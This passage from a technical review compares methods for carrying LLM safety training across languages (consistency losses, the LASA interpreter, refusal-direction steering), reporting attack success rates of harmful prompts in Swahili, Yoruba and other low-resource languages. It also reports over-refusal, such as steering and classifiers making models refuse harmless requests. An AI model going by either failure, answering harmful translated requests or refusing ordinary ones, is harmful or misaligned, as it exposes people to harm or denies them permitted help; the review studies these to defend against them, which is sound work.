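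The result depends on the quality of the English training, because a consistency loss can only spread to other languages the refusals that the English data produce. MLC also helped when combined with SFT, ORPO or SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model), but the gains were smaller with SFT and ORPO, which were weaker on their own.

### Held-out languages

MultiJail covers five languages that were not in the MLC training data: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. These are the average ASRs in percent:

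| Model | Languages | Before | English DPO | English DPO and MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | five trained | 17.27 | 10.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | five held-out | 8.06 | 3.62 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | five trained | 4.38 | 2.73 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | five held-out | 4.13 | 2.79 | 0.38 |

On Qwen, the figures for held-out languages correspond to 127 successful attacks out of 1,575 before training, 57 after English DPO and 8 with MLC. The transfer is real, but attack success rates in these languages were already very low before training. The highest was 10.16%, in Javanese, while Bengali and Swahili, both among the trained languages, were above 30%. English DPO alone also removed more than half of the successful attacks in the held-out languages.

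This test therefore can't show whether MLC would close a large safety gap in a language absent from its training data. The test of MSD on Llama-3-8B was harder, because Swahili was held out and started at 69.52%, though that figure includes invalid answers. A comparable test of MLC would leave Swahili or Kurdish out of the translated prompts.

### Model size and training data

Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the average safety rate over the ten languages, in percent.

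| Model | Before | English DPO | English DPO and MLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 50.17 | 66.50 | 94.11 |
| 3B | 53.67 | 63.67 | 92.45 |
| 7B | 59.55 | 66.44 | 95.94 |

The benefit of English DPO alone shrank as the models grew, from 16 points to 10 and then 7. In Swahili, it raised the safety rate by 23 points in the 1.5B model but by only 1 point in the 7B model. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models share more of their internal components between languages, while larger ones develop separate components for each. Krasnodębska and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but their smaller model often switched to English, and Bu and colleagues do not report how often theirs did. MLC worked about equally well at all three sizes, but no one has published results for it on a model larger than 9B.

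MLC adds little training data because prompts are short. English DPO used 0.59 million tokens, and DPO with MLC used about 1.8 million. Bu and colleagues put MPO at about 15 million tokens and LDR, another cross-lingual method, at about 64 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MPO because they ran it on their full dataset, while the original MPO experiments used only 700 preference pairs, or roughly 0.4 million tokens at the same average length. MLC's more durable advantage is that it doesn't require translating or checking responses.

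### Which layer to align

The main experiments applied the loss to the last layer. When Bu and colleagues tried other layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the safety rate and the agreement between languages both rose with depth and leveled off near the last layer. But accuracy on MMMLU-lite, a smaller version of the MMMLU test of multilingual knowledge, improved when they aligned a middle or fairly late layer and dropped when they aligned the last one. They conclude that middle layers offer a better balance, which fits the idea of a semantic bottleneck, a middle layer where prompts cluster by meaning more than by language.

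The high safety rate at the last layer may be explained by how models choose their next token. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Qwen and Gemma rescale this vector before using it, so only its direction matters. If the vector had the same direction for a Swahili prompt and its English translation, the model would give every possible first token the same probability in both cases. MLC would then amount to copying the English opening into every language. Since the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses, this would be very effective for safety.

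Bu and colleagues report that after training with the consistency loss, the model often responds in English to prompts in low-resource languages. They also expect aligning the last layer to cause some loss of language-specific ability. The Bengali and Swahili answers printed in the paper both begin with "I'm sorry" in English. In the Swahili example, the model responds that the question seems to be in Swahili and asks the user to rephrase it in English or another language. This avoids harm, but someone who speaks only Swahili could not read it. The paper does not report how often the model answers in the prompt's language.

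The linear projection makes the constraint milder, because the loss applies only to the part of the hidden state that $W$ preserves. To measure the effect, the researchers either removed the projection or replaced it with an autoencoder (a small network that compresses a vector and reconstructs it). They also replaced the singular-value loss with one that directly raises the cosine similarity between each pair of languages. Finally, they trained on worse translations, either from NLLB or from GPT-4o with 30% of the sentences deliberately damaged. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

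| Version | Average safety rate | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.55 | 55.16 |
| English DPO | 66.44 | 54.59 |
| DPO and MLC | 95.94 | 52.66 |
| Without the projection | 98.11 | 47.35 |
| With an autoencoder | 83.17 | 47.37 |
| With a pairwise cosine loss | 98.05 | 45.92 |
| With NLLB translations | 96.83 | 47.81 |
| With 30% damaged translations | 96.56 | 45.84 |

The stricter versions gained about 2 points of safety and lost 5 to 7 points of multilingual accuracy. The gradient of a pairwise cosine loss is equally strong at every level of similarity, whereas that of a low-temperature softmax weakens as similarity rises, which probably explains most of the difference between the two losses. Safety peaked at a weight $\lambda$ of about 0.8, but multilingual accuracy was highest between 0.2 and 0.4, where it exceeded the original model's, and fell at 0.8 and above.

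In English, accuracy on MMLU, the test on which MMMLU-lite is based, stayed between 76.17% and 76.55% in every version. The damage occurred only in other languages and varied by model. On Gemma, MLC raised the MMMLU-lite score from 49.25% to 54.61%. Bu and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma's multilingual representations are more robust.

### Keeping the languages distinct

MLC has no term that preserves information about which language a prompt is in. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed *LENS* to address this problem before their work on MPO. LENS aims to improve general ability in other languages, and its main experiments do not test safety.

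LENS begins by averaging the last-token hidden states of 300 prompts in each language. A singular value decomposition then splits these averages into one direction common to all languages and a separate subspace, perpendicular to it, that describes how the languages differ. Let $P_a$ and $P_s$ be the projections onto these two parts, $x_t$ and $x_{\text{en}}$ the hidden states of a prompt in the target language and in English, and $x^{\text{ref}}$ the corresponding hidden state in the original model. The loss has three terms:

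$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\lVert P_a(x_t - x_{\text{en}})\rVert^2 + \lVert P_s(x_t - x_t^{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_t\delta_t\rVert^2 + \lambda_3\lVert x_{\text{en}} - x_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the target-language hidden states toward English along the shared direction. The second moves them away from English within the language-specific subspace. Here $\delta_t$ is the direction from the English average to the target-language average, and $\lambda_t$ sets how far to move. The third term penalizes changes to the English hidden states, as a similar term in MPO does.

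Training with LENS used 200 prompts per language and changed only the top layers, the last two of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Before training, this model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese only 43.75% of the time. After training, it did so 97.50% of the time, and its score for open-ended Chinese answers rose from 2.72 to 5.77 out of 10. Its English score rose slightly, from 6.99 to 7.21. Llama-3.1-8B already answered in Chinese 93.75% of the time. That share did not change, and its Chinese score rose only from 5.38 to 5.96. Much of the gain on Llama-3 may therefore come from answering in the right language.

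Experiments with the weights of the three terms support this interpretation. Strengthening the pull toward English improved the model's understanding of Chinese but did little for its writing, while strengthening the push away from English improved both by a larger amount. When Zhao and colleagues removed the term that keeps English fixed, performance in Chinese fell sharply, much as MPO failed on Llama when its English target was allowed to change.

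A term like LENS's second one might stop MLC from drifting into English. It is less clear that LENS itself could transfer refusals, because its first term matches the two languages along only one direction. That direction is computed from the average hidden states of general prompts, so harmful and harmless requests may not differ along it.

### Keeping the prompts distinct

The MLC loss compares each prompt only with its own translations. It would therefore reach its minimum if the model mapped every prompt, harmful or harmless, to the same vector in every language, which researchers call collapse. The projection could cause this by itself if $W$ were zero, because it would then always return $b$.

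Liu and colleagues guard against this in the version for video, sound and text by adding a contrastive loss, which pushes the main directions of different items apart. By default, it has the same weight as the singular-value loss. Without it, retrieval accuracy fell on all four datasets they tested. MLC, which Xiaohao Liu also worked on, uses the singular-value loss without this safeguard. In experiments with image models, *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) also found that representations stayed confined to a few directions when training only pulled matching items together. An explicit regularizer kept them more varied, except in one run where the pull was too strong.

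Contrastive training was already in use for aligning languages. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving In-context Learning of Multilingual Generative Language Models with Cross-lingual Alignment*, average the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence to get a vector $h_i$, and do the same for its translation to get $h_i^+$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}$$

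The sum runs over the translation and the other sentences in the batch, which serve as negatives. The loss is lower when a sentence is closer to its translation than to the negatives. With one negative and a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the translation has a cosine of 1 and the negative a cosine of 0. If all the vectors are identical, the loss rises to 0.69, whereas under MLC identical vectors give the lowest possible loss.

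Even with this protection, the contrastive loss alone lowered the average accuracy of XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, on five English and Chinese tasks from 52.94% to 50.23%, perhaps because it interfered with predicting the next word. Li and colleagues therefore combine it with training in which the model reads an instruction in one language and answers in another. Average accuracy was 55.31% with that training alone and 55.97% with both. Aligning the first layer worked best for them, whereas MLC was safest when it aligned the last. Pairing each language with English worked slightly better on average than pairing all languages with one another, which is closer to what MLC does.

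Li and colleagues tested their loss only on general tasks. The loss treats any two different sentences as negatives, so it pushes two harmful requests apart just as it pushes a harmful request away from a harmless one. In safety training, it would therefore prevent complete collapse but would not specifically protect the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, which matters for refusal.

In MLC, the English alignment loss and the model's existing knowledge probably prevent complete collapse. If all prompts had become identical at the last layer, the model could not have kept its English MMLU score. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the languages it was trained on also fell only from 51.17% to 48.51%.

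A partial merger could still have occurred, with harmless requests on sensitive topics moving closer to harmful ones. This is more likely because Bu and colleagues kept only training prompts with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Neither loss penalizes the model for refusing a harmless request. In a language like Swahili, where the original model seldom refused, the trained model could lower the loss by learning to refuse almost any Swahili request.

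The experiment with damaged translations is consistent with this. The researchers cut sentences short or inserted unrelated text, yet the safety rate stayed at 96.56%. They take this as a sign that safety is a high-level property that tolerates noise. But a model that refuses most requests in a language, whatever their content, would also tolerate noise, and the falling MMMLU-lite score shows that the damage affected other abilities. The model's request to rephrase a Swahili question is also ambiguous, since a model could give the same reply to a harmless question it did not understand.

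Bu and colleagues can't settle the matter with their similarity plots, which compare only translations of the same prompt. Comparing different prompts would reveal any merger, and Li and colleagues use a suitable measure, called uniformity:

$$\ell_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, e^{-2\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are the vectors for two randomly chosen sentences. The value is zero if all vectors are the same and falls as they spread out. Computing it separately for harmful prompts, harmless prompts and the two combined would suggest whether MLC had pushed the two groups together.

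Counting refusals of harmless requests would be a more direct check, but Bu and colleagues did not do this. They tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, MultiJail, MMLU and MMMLU-lite, none of which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) shows that such a test is feasible by reporting refusal rates by language for both harmful and harmless prompts. In low-resource languages, the models refused an average of 9.8% of the harmless ones. Running the same test before and after MLC training would show how much of the 92.78% safety rate in Swahili comes from recognizing harmful requests.

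## Attaching safety to a layer organized by meaning

The MLC loss trains a model to represent translations of a prompt similarly. Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA; Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on similarity that already exists. It locates a middle layer where a prompt and its translations lie close together, trains a small classifier there to recognize harmful requests, then trains the model to respond according to the classifier's output. With safety training in only English, Chinese and Korean, LASA cut Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate in Swahili from 46% to 8% on MultiJail.

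### Finding the layer

The researchers record the hidden states of a set of prompts in several languages at every layer, then group them in two ways. Grouping by prompt puts a question and all its translations in one cluster, while grouping by language puts all Swahili prompts in one cluster. The silhouette score measures how well each grouping fits. For a hidden state $x$, let $a(x)$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b(x)$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

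$$s(x) = \frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max\big(a(x),\,b(x)\big)}$$

The value is close to 1 if $x$ is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if another cluster is nearer. Suppose a Swahili question is 2 units from its translations on average and 5 units from the nearest other question. Grouping by prompt gives it a score of $(5-2)/5 = 0.6$. If it is 5 units from other Swahili prompts and 4.8 from English ones, grouping by language gives it a score of $(4.8-5)/5 = -0.04$.

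Averaging over all hidden states at layer $\ell$ gives one score for each grouping. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the grouping by prompt has the largest lead:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\left(S_\ell^{\text{prompt}} - S_\ell^{\text{language}}\right)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, language dominates the early layers, meaning dominates the middle ones, and language returns near the end, where the model prepares to write in a particular language. The rule chose these layers:

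| Model | Bottleneck layer | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 32 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 28 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29 | 48 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 64 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 40 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42 | 64 | 65.6% |

On Llama, the pattern looked similar with translations from GPT-4o, Google Translate and NLLB. The paper doesn't list the languages used to find the layer, but its examples include Swahili and Bengali. If those languages helped determine the layer, they were held out only from the safety training, not from the choice of layer.

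*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar rule. At each layer, it takes the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations, then subtracts the average for unrelated sentences in the two languages. It chooses the layer with the largest difference, which was layer 57 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B. *OMNIGUARD* trains a harm classifier at that layer but leaves the model's own behavior unchanged.

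### From a safety judgment to a response

LASA's classifier is called the Safety Semantic Interpreter. It is a small neural network with roughly a quarter of a percent as many weights as an 8B model. It takes the hidden state from the bottleneck layer and returns a number $z$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability that the prompt is harmful. While the interpreter trains, the language model stays frozen. With $s = 1$ for harmful prompts and $s = 0$ for harmless ones, the loss is

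$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSI}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[s\log\sigma(z) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(z))\big]$$

The researchers then train the language model itself. In their formulas, the response depends on $z$, but in practice the interpreter's output becomes a sentence. If the interpreter flags a prompt, the model receives an English notice, before it answers, that the query is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

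For this stage, Yang and colleagues use a loss based on KTO, a preference method that needs single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\omega(w)\,\sigma\left(\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)} - \kappa\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the label, $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss reacts, and $\kappa$ is a baseline for how far the model has drifted from its frozen copy. The paper does not give the sign of the weight $\omega(w)$, but it has to be negative for desirable responses because minimizing the loss should make them more probable.

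This stage changes the language model's weights, so it may also change the hidden states that the interpreter reads. The paper doesn't report whether the interpreter is still as accurate afterwards.

### Results in trained and held-out languages

The harmful prompts for training the language model came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals. The ordinary requests came from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. GPT-4o translated the data into Chinese and Korean. The table shows the MultiJail ASR in percent. KTO is the most informative baseline because it uses the same data and nearly the same loss, but no interpreter.

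| Language | In training data | Llama-3.1-8B before | KTO | LASA | Qwen2.5-7B before | KTO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 13 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | yes | 13 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean | yes | 37 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Italian | no | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Vietnamese | no | 14 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Arabic | no | 11 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Thai | no | 17 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
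| Javanese | no | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Bengali | no | 39 | 9 | 5 | 27 | 11 | 5 |
| Swahili | no | 46 | 19 | 8 | 56 | 57 | 13 |
| **Average** | | **21.0** | **3.4** | **1.7** | **12.5** | **7.8** | **2.5** |

Ordinary KTO already worked well in most held-out languages, so the interpreter could improve little there. Swahili accounts for about two-thirds of LASA's advantage over KTO on Llama and more than four-fifths on Qwen. The rates are whole numbers, so each language was probably tested on about 100 prompts, and differences of one or two points mean little.

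The second test used translations of HarmBench, an English set of harmful requests. These are the ASRs in percent, with averages over the same ten languages:

| Training | Llama, average | Llama, Swahili | Llama, Bengali | Qwen, average | Qwen, Swahili | Qwen, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 58 | 65 | 25.1 | 86 | 52 |
| SFT | 9.7 | 45 | 29 | 10.3 | 67 | 16 |
| KTO | 5.4 | 25 | 15 | 13.5 | 73 | 28 |
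| ORPO | 4.3 | 23 | 15 | 7.5 | 56 | 14 |
| MPO | 7.6 | 31 | 19 | 14.7 | 72 | 32 |
| LASA | 3.9 | 16 | 17 | 5.6 | 25 | 16 |

LASA had the lowest average on both models, but ORPO did slightly better in Bengali. Neither DPO nor CPO, a preference method originally designed for machine translation, matched LASA's averages. On MultiJail, MPO reduced the ASR in Swahili, for which it had no preference pairs, from 46% to 28% on Llama and from 56% to 46% on Qwen.

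LASA lowered the average ASR across both benchmarks from 24.7% to 2.8% on Llama and from 18.8% to 4.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. The ASR stayed at around 4% in the larger Qwen2.5 models and in three Qwen3 models, up to 32B. Replacing KTO with SFT or ORPO in the final stage gave similar averages, between 2.9% and 4.0%. Qwen's ASR in Swahili was 59% with SFT alone and 15.5% with SFT and the interpreter, so the interpreter's benefit does not depend on KTO.

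General ability changed little on Llama. On Qwen, accuracy on multilingual MMLU rose from 48.78% to 58.28%, while accuracy on grade-school math in languages other than English fell from 61.12% to 59.40%. (The paper appears to have swapped the column headings for math and MT-Bench.) A gain of almost ten points on a knowledge test is hard to attribute to safety training. It may come from the ordinary instruction data or from changes in how the model formats its answers.

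The Swahili results are less certain because of how answers were scored. GPT-4o labeled an answer safe if it contained nothing unsafe, so a meaningless answer could pass, which it could not in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Some of the Qwen refusals printed in the LASA paper are barely coherent. One Swahili answer is an apology for not knowing what to ask for before, and another is a refusal to explain gun printing "peacefully and without loss." When people checked 200 Llama answers, GPT-4o's labels were 96.5% accurate overall but only 80% accurate in Swahili.

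A lower ASR can come from more failed answers instead of more refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared English with four lower-resource languages in four models with 3B to 14B parameters. The average rate of harm fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other languages, but refusals stayed near 25% while failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. LASA's Swahili gains over KTO seem too large for failed answers alone to explain, since both methods start from the same model, but the LASA paper does not count refusals and failed answers separately.

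### Moving the interpreter to other layers

To test whether the layer matters, Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter at two layers near Llama's input and two near its output. The ASR was lowest at the bottleneck and rose toward both ends. With the interpreter at the last layer, the average ASR was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for KTO without an interpreter.

A badly placed interpreter is therefore worse than none, probably because the model learns to refuse when the notice is present and to answer when it is absent. If the interpreter misses a Swahili request, the missing notice may make the model more likely to comply. Bu and colleagues found that MLC was safest when applied at the last layer, but their loss makes the representations of translations more similar there. LASA's interpreter has to work with representations that the last layer still separates by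 language.

Verma and colleagues also found, in a different model, that a middle layer works better than one near either end. OMNIGUARD's average accuracy on four toxicity datasets was 73.4% at the chosen layer, 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. Neither experiment compares the chosen layer with its close neighbors, so they don't show that the selection rule finds the best layer.

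### When an English boundary also covers Swahili

The argument for LASA is geometric. If a Swahili prompt lies close to its English translation, a boundary between harmful and harmless English prompts should put both on the same side. For a linear classifier $f(h) = w\cdot h + b$, the two scores can differ by at most

$$|f(h_{\text{sw}}) - f(h_{\text{en}})| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{sw}} - h_{\text{en}}\rVert$$

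The Swahili prompt must therefore get the same label if it is closer to the English prompt than the English prompt is to the boundary. For example, if the two prompts are 2 units apart, they must get the same label when the English prompt is 4 units from the boundary, but could get different labels when it is 1 unit away. The same reasoning applies to LASA's interpreter, which is nonlinear, using the distance to its curved boundary.

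The silhouette score compares the distance between a prompt's translations with the distance to other prompts, but it doesn't measure how well a layer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A question about poisoning a neighbor's dog and one about foods that are poisonous to dogs could each form a tight cluster with its translations, while the two clusters lie close together because they share a topic. A layer can then have a high score and still be a poor place to tell the two requests apart.

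Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that the middle layers represent harm as well as topic. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama's hidden states at those layers, harmful English and Swahili prompts form one group and harmless ones form another. They do not report how similar the harmless prompts were to the harmful ones, so the separation could reflect topic alone, for example if the harmful prompts were about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking.

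The same concern applies to low-resource languages more generally. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* supports the view behind LASA that models can represent harm in these languages without acting on it. But *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* found that harmful and harmless prompts were less separated in these languages than in English, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts were only weakly connected to English safety representations. The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that an English-trained classifier worked much less well in Swahili when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

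LASA also depends on how well the model understands the target language, as its authors acknowledge. For the Qwen2.5 series, they plotted the interpreter's accuracy in Swahili against the model's MMLU accuracy in Swahili and fitted a curve:

$$\text{Acc}^{\text{safety}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\text{Acc}^{\text{MMLU}}}\right)$$

The interpreter's accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off. The fitted curve matches the data very closely ($R^2 = 0.988$), but it has three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six models in this series. The experiments also don't cover languages that the models barely know. Llama averaged 44.3% and Qwen 43.3% on MMLU in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, well above chance (25%).

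A harmful meaning can also be too indirect for the middle layer to represent, even if each word is familiar. LASA and ORPO both reduced the ASR from 29% to 3% on emoji prompts that closely matched a harmful sentence. On prompts whose meaning took several steps to work out, LASA reduced the ASR from 33% to 11%, while ORPO reduced it to 4%.

### Costs and over-refusal

An added loss such as MLC affects only training, but anyone who deploys a model with LASA also has to run its interpreter on every prompt and insert the interpreter's notice. The interpreter adds little computation because the hidden state is already available. OMNIGUARD's classifier took 0.04 seconds on a test set where the fastest separate safety model took 4.85 seconds.

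Because a separate interpreter doesn't write text, developers can train it on a large and varied set of harmful requests without damaging the model's language ability. LASA also doesn't push representations of different languages together, which may help the model keep answering in the user's language.

The main risk is over-refusal, because a false alarm gives the model an explicit instruction to refuse. Yang and colleagues report neither the interpreter's false-alarm rate nor how often the trained model refuses harmless requests, and they leave out ambiguous requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), simple classifiers on the hidden states of four models flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. LASA's interpreter may do better, but testing this would require harmless requests of this kind in every language.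 *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) offers a useful design for such a test, pairing requests that have the same topic and similar phrasing but ask for different actions.

The interpreter's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared similar classifiers with models' own refusals, setting each classifier to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The classifiers were then no better than the refusals at catching harmful prompts. LASA could still help in a language such as Swahili, where the model's own refusals are unreliable, but its ASRs alone don't show how many false alarms come with the improvement.

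Developers also have to find the layer again for each model. The rule gives layer 29 for both Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, although the larger model has 16 more layers. The layer where translations are closest may also not be the best one for recognizing harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, Balani and Panda's classifier for difficult English cases worked best at layer 23, while LASA uses layer 19.

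## The refusal direction across languages and steering with it

LASA trains a model to turn a judgment about harm into a refusal. Steering needs no training, only a vector such as the refusal direction, which researchers can compute from a few hundred prompts. Adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests in most languages, but had less effect in languages where the model seldom refuses. It also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

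### Computing the direction

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls refusal in many chat models. To find it, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $N$. They record the hidden state $h(x)$ at a chosen layer and a token position near the end of each prompt, then subtract one average from the other:

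$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x) \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert} \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot \hat r$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts, so $r$ mainly reflects the difference between the two groups. The projection $s(x)$ measures how far a prompt lies toward the harmful side.

Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions in 14 languages, using models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each language, they discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, then sampled 128 harmful and 128 harmless translated prompts. They calculated a candidate direction at every layer and several token positions, excluded any that changed the model's ordinary predictions too much, and kept the one with the strongest influence on refusal.

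Intervening on a refusal direction from a language in which the models already refused reliably affected refusal in all the other languages. Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen and somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two.

### Parallel directions, overlapping prompts

The transfer has a geometric explanation. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each language's refusal direction and the differences between harmful and harmless prompts in other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was consistently high and peaked around layer 12. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern at somewhat later layers. If the directions are nearly parallel, moving a Thai prompt's activations along the English direction also moves them toward those of harmful Thai prompts.

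Cosine similarity ignores length, however, so two languages can have parallel directions even if harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart in one and close together in the other. Wang and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which LASA uses to find its layer. Here the two clusters are harmful and harmless prompts, and a higher score means a clearer separation:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
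|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation between clusters is a key reason why harmful requests succeed in other languages. The scores support this only partly. Llama's lowest score is in German, in which it complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts, while its second-highest is in Yoruba, in which it complied with 82.9%. They attribute the Yoruba score to a compact harmful cluster, which raises the silhouette score even when the clusters are close together. The score is therefore a poor guide to safety in Yoruba.

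The positions of individual prompts are better evidence. In two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that it refused. To test whether this position affects compliance, the researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states of answered and refused harmful prompts, then subtracted it from the hidden states of the answered ones. Compliance with these prompts fell from 100% to 25% or less in all three models and all six languages tested, and to zero in 8 of the 18 combinations. Some combinations involved very few prompts. In German, for example, Gemma had answered only about 8 of the 572. Yoruba was not tested.

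### Adding the direction as a defense

To encourage refusal, steering adds the direction to the hidden states at one layer, at every token position:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha\,\hat r \qquad s'(x) = s(x) + \alpha$$

The second equation follows because $\hat r$ has length 1. Every prompt moves by the same amount $\alpha$, whatever it asks for.

Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful prompts to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well, and compliance also fell to near zero in most languages in Llama and Qwen. Compliance stayed higher in Yoruba than in the other languages whichever direction the researchers used. They suggest that refusal is hard to induce in a language for which the model has almost no safety alignment.

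This experiment used only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses any prompt whose projection onto the refusal direction is at least 2. Harmful English prompts lie at 4, harmful Yoruba prompts at 1 and harmless Yoruba prompts at 0.8. Without steering, the model refuses the harmful English prompts and answers all the Yoruba ones. Adding 1.5 moves the two Yoruba groups to 2.5 and 2.3, so the model now refuses the harmless Yoruba prompts as well as the harmful ones.

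A shared direction does not ensure selective refusal, since the English and Yoruba directions could be perfectly parallel in this example. A smaller push of 1.1 would place the group averages on opposite sides of the threshold, at 2.1 and 1.9. But real prompts vary around their group's average, and these averages are so close to the threshold that many prompts would land on the wrong side. Steering would work much better if the harmless Yoruba prompts averaged −1, because adding 1.5 would move that average only to 0.5.

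### Steering only the harmful prompts

The more favorable case may be common. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and projected prompts in 23 languages onto it. They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher projection than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts.

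Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower projections onto the refusal direction on average, like the Yoruba prompts in the example. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Adding the refusal direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed stronger steering, and the models still answered some harmful prompts.

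These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' low silhouette scores. A silhouette score uses distances across the whole hidden state, most of which has little to do with harm, while the AUC uses one direction chosen for its link to harm. The AUC may also be inflated, because the harmless prompts are translations of everyday Alpaca instructions, which are easy to tell from harmful requests.

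If harmful and harmless prompts are separable, a classifier can select which ones to steer. Aziz and colleagues trained one on hidden states from the high-resource languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Their method adds the refusal direction when the classifier flags a prompt and suppresses it otherwise, to limit over-refusal.

They measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. Their method averaged 54.5 in the six low-resource languages, while two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same amount of data. Without steering, the models refused 43.9% of the harmful prompts and 9.8% of the harmless ones, a selectivity of about 34. CAST therefore left selectivity almost unchanged, and AdaSteer greatly reduced it by making the models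 refuse many harmless requests, which a count of refusals on harmful prompts alone would not show.

The classifier's results still vary by model. With Gemma and Qwen, the method improved selectivity even when the threshold was set using only high-resource languages, while Llama benefited from examples in the target language. Collecting 64 labeled prompts takes far less work than collecting preference data, but someone who knows the language still has to check them.

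### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

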